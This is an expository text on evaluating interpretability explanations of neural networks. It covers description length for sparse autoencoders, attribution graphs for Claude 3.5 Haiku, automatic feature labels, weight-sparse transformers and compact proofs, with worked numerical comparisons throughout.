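A reader who sees that features 4,102 and 17,950 are active also needs to know what they stand for. L₀ counts the active features but leaves out the information needed to interpret them, so a designer can lower it by making the dictionary larger and its features more specific.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length instead. If the dictionary has D features and each strength takes B bits, the active features at one token take at most about

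$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The second term pays for naming each active feature, so it rises with the size of the dictionary. An existing autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 active features per token out of 25,000. With 7 bits for each strength, that comes to

$$65 \times (7 + \log_2 25{,}000) \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits}$$

Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. An extreme dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, the fewest possible, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, although their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. The extreme dictionary still needs more bits than the ordinary one, but the difference is much smaller than they report. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the autoencoder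 explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are lossless.

The formula counts the bits needed to name the features but not those needed to learn what the features are. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the decoder separately and only once, so its share per token becomes minor when the dictionary describes a large amount of text. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the decoder's patterns contain 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. That adds roughly 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens, but about 1.3 million bits per token for someone who wants to understand a single 100-token prompt.

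A person would learn labels rather than patterns, but the same problem arises. With ten-word labels, the whole dictionary would be 250,000 words long and take about 17 hours to read at 238 words a minute. The reader could look up only the active features, whose labels total at most 650 words for one token. For a 100-token prompt, the total could be up to 65,000 words, though some features would recur.

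Description length also helps to decide when a more specific feature is worth having. Suppose one feature marks French text and another marks legal text, and each is active on 10% of tokens. A larger dictionary could instead have three features: French legal text, other French text and other legal text. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this kind of split always lowers L₀ but doesn't always shorten the description. Using their formulas, the results for two levels of overlap are:

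| Tokens that are both French and legal | Features | Active features per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 9% | 3 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

If French and legal text are unrelated, the third feature isn't worth its cost. If they nearly always occur together, it is.

Splitting happens in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" would be active on all twelve, but no feature was. Features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

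Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their approach on images of handwritten digits by comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest autoencoders had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the densest had features that looked like small fragments. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. People might also describe a digit by its strokes, but this comparison is a judgement from looking at the pictures, and the length of a description in bits doesn't measure how hard it is to read.

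A second proposed requirement is that a reader can understand each feature without considering the others. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could learn how every pair interacts. If the features meet this requirement, a reader can study them one at a time, like the terms of a weighted sum, but still has to understand each one.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues explain how a model arrives at one output for one prompt. They start with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what some of the network's layers will output, instead of rebuilding a layer's activations. The rest of the procedure goes like this:

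1. They replace those layers with the transcoder's features and copy the original model's attention patterns for the prompt.
2. They add error terms that make up for every remaining difference from the original.
3. They draw a graph in which the nodes are tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs. An edge shows how much one node adds to another.
4. They prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
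5. They group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply this to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly finishes it with "Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

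The error terms in step 2 make the outputs match exactly, so agreement on the output isn't evidence that the features explain anything. Without the error terms and copied attention patterns, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded prompts on which the original was very confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also use a completeness score, roughly the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors.

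With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 of the edges, while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give four versions of the graph:

| Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses little, about 0.0004 per node removed. Cutting it from 55 to 27 loses about 0.004 per node, ten times as much, so a graph small enough to take in quickly has lost a lot.

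Other pruned graphs are larger, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so most readers will look at the hand-drawn diagram instead. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour this diagram explains, because it leaves out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features for "this is a math problem". The completeness score applies only to the pruned graph. The same problem arises when someone trims a LIME explanation after measuring its fidelity, but people making these diagrams also merge features by hand.

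Even an unpruned graph can leave out the main step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with three dates as options. In the graph, the answer "B" led back to a feature that marks the correct option, but the graph didn't show how the model identified that option. That step depended on attention, which the method copies from the original model without explaining it.

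The features may also interact in ways that don't match the original network. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the feature-based model and the original network, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate relies on their own judgment of what was satisfying, and they add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

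### Describing a feature in a few words

A feature's label is a short explanation, and researchers can measure its fidelity. In a common method, a language model reads only the label and predicts where the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity. In another method, the language model gets a mixed set of texts and uses the label to pick out the ones in which the feature is active.

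An error that Ameisen and colleagues made shows how such a score works. They found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, but from ordinary text they had first taken it for a feature for sums that end in 5. There are 100 ordered pairs of final digits, and ten of them have a sum ending in 5. If the feature is active on 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, the wrong label correctly predicts its activity for 92 of the 100 pairs, with eight false alarms. The correlation is much less flattering:

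$$\frac{2 \times 90 - 8 \times 0}{\sqrt{10 \times 2 \times 98 \times 90}} = \frac{180}{420} \approx 0.43$$

(The numerator adds the 2 pairs the label correctly marks as active to the 90 it correctly marks as inactive.) If the test texts included 6 + 9 but no other sums that end in 5, the wrong label would get a perfect score. The choice of test inputs therefore matters as much here as it does for a surrogate.

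Both labels are short, so allowing longer ones wouldn't have prevented that mistake. For other features, a short label must omit something. Ameisen and colleagues put one feature in a group labelled "Michael Jordan" although it was more active on the word "synergy". That label is reasonable for a prompt about basketball, but it would mislead someone interpreting the feature's activity on a business report. How strongly a feature is active can also carry information, so a label that describes only when it is active may be incomplete.

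Ameisen and colleagues used two automatic scores, and features from larger dictionaries did better on both. But larger dictionaries need more labels. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and at ten words per label, reading them all nonstop would take about 2.4 years. Automatic labelling can produce that many, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found labels written by people more reliable. A high score from a language model also doesn't show that a person could use the label equally well.

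### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train the network so that its circuits are small. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. As with tree regularisation, this produces a different model from the one ordinary training would produce.

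One study compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set loss, usually 0.15, with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. When the sparse and dense models had comparable loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges.

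One circuit closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened them. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

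Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Similarly capable dense models had the same weakness. The explanation therefore helped the researchers predict mistakes on new inputs, which is a stricter test of an explanation than whether people find its diagram convincing.

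The simplified bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. Someone studying only how the model handles this task may be able to ignore these edges, but they are needed to understand what else the same components do. The string circuit is easier to isolate because it uses 9 of its components' 41 edges.

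The number of non-zero weights omits something too. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, but it offers more places for those weights to be. Gao and colleagues note that recording the positions takes roughly

$$L_0 \log N$$

bits, where L₀ is now the number of non-zero weights and N is the total number of weights. The cost is like that of naming features in a large dictionary.

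The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of comparable capability. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues haven't been able to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

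They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with connections that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. A second test, on colons at the ends of lines, showed a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

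A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tries to explain weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of dense models. This would let people check an explanation in small pieces, but if a model had 10 million non-zero weights, explaining each in ten words would still produce a text that takes over nine months to read without a break.

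### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

An explanation of how a network works can also help prove how well it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 tiny transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most.

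The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid most of this work. Gross and colleagues estimate a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
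| Split the network into three paths and check fewer cases | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. These drops are only in the guarantee, since the networks are equally accurate in every row. In the last two rows, proofs of about the same length give very different guarantees.

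The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation treats several small effects as noise. In practice they may mostly cancel out, but unless the proof shows this, it has to allow for all of them pushing towards a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors can grow quickly as they combine, until the guarantee is worthless. They consider this a major obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

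Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the simplified account of attention was closer to what the network did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple any explanation of a network's mechanism is. So far, this is most practical for very small networks.

A compact proof is short only for a computer. At one operation a second, 2²¹ operations would take a person 24 days without a break. The sentence about attending to large numbers and copying them is easy to read, but it gives no guarantee by itself.

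### Limits set by readers and limits set by screens

In the experiments with rules and price formulas, researchers varied the size of an explanation and recorded how well people used it. The sizes in this section have other origins:

| Size | What determined it |
|---|---|
| Active features per token in the transcoders | What the researchers found readable in their own interface |
| Nodes and edges in a pruned attribution graph | Thresholds chosen by hand to keep graphs manageable |
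| Edges in a weight-sparse circuit | The smallest circuit found that reached the set loss |
| Bits per token in a sparse autoencoder | The shortest code for a given reconstruction error |
| Length of a compact proof | The computation needed to check it |

None of these limits comes from measuring readers' performance. The first two are closest to a limit for people, but they reflect what experts could manage on a screen. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active features in the low hundreds, and their largest transcoders averaged 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call their pruning thresholds arbitrary. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each.

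An interface that lets readers open one node at a time can make a large graph easier to use. Lindsey and colleagues found their interactive viewer essential. They report that, when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually get the overall picture in one to two hours. That may be acceptable for a researcher investigating one output, but it is too slow for someone who has to check hundreds a day.

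People outside the original team have used attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues use Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, to present replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that other specialists can apply the method, but it doesn't measure how often they read a graph correctly or how large a graph they can handle.

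Researchers could test readers with the four versions of the acronym graph, which have 27, 55, 137 and 236 nodes. They would randomly assign each person one version, ask what the model would output if a particular group of features were suppressed, and run the model to find the right answer. The questions should involve effects that pass through several steps, because the way Ameisen and colleagues intervene on features nearly guarantees that the direct effects in a graph will appear. A control group should see only the prompt and the names of the suppressed features, since many people could guess how suppressing the features for one word would change the acronym without seeing a graph.
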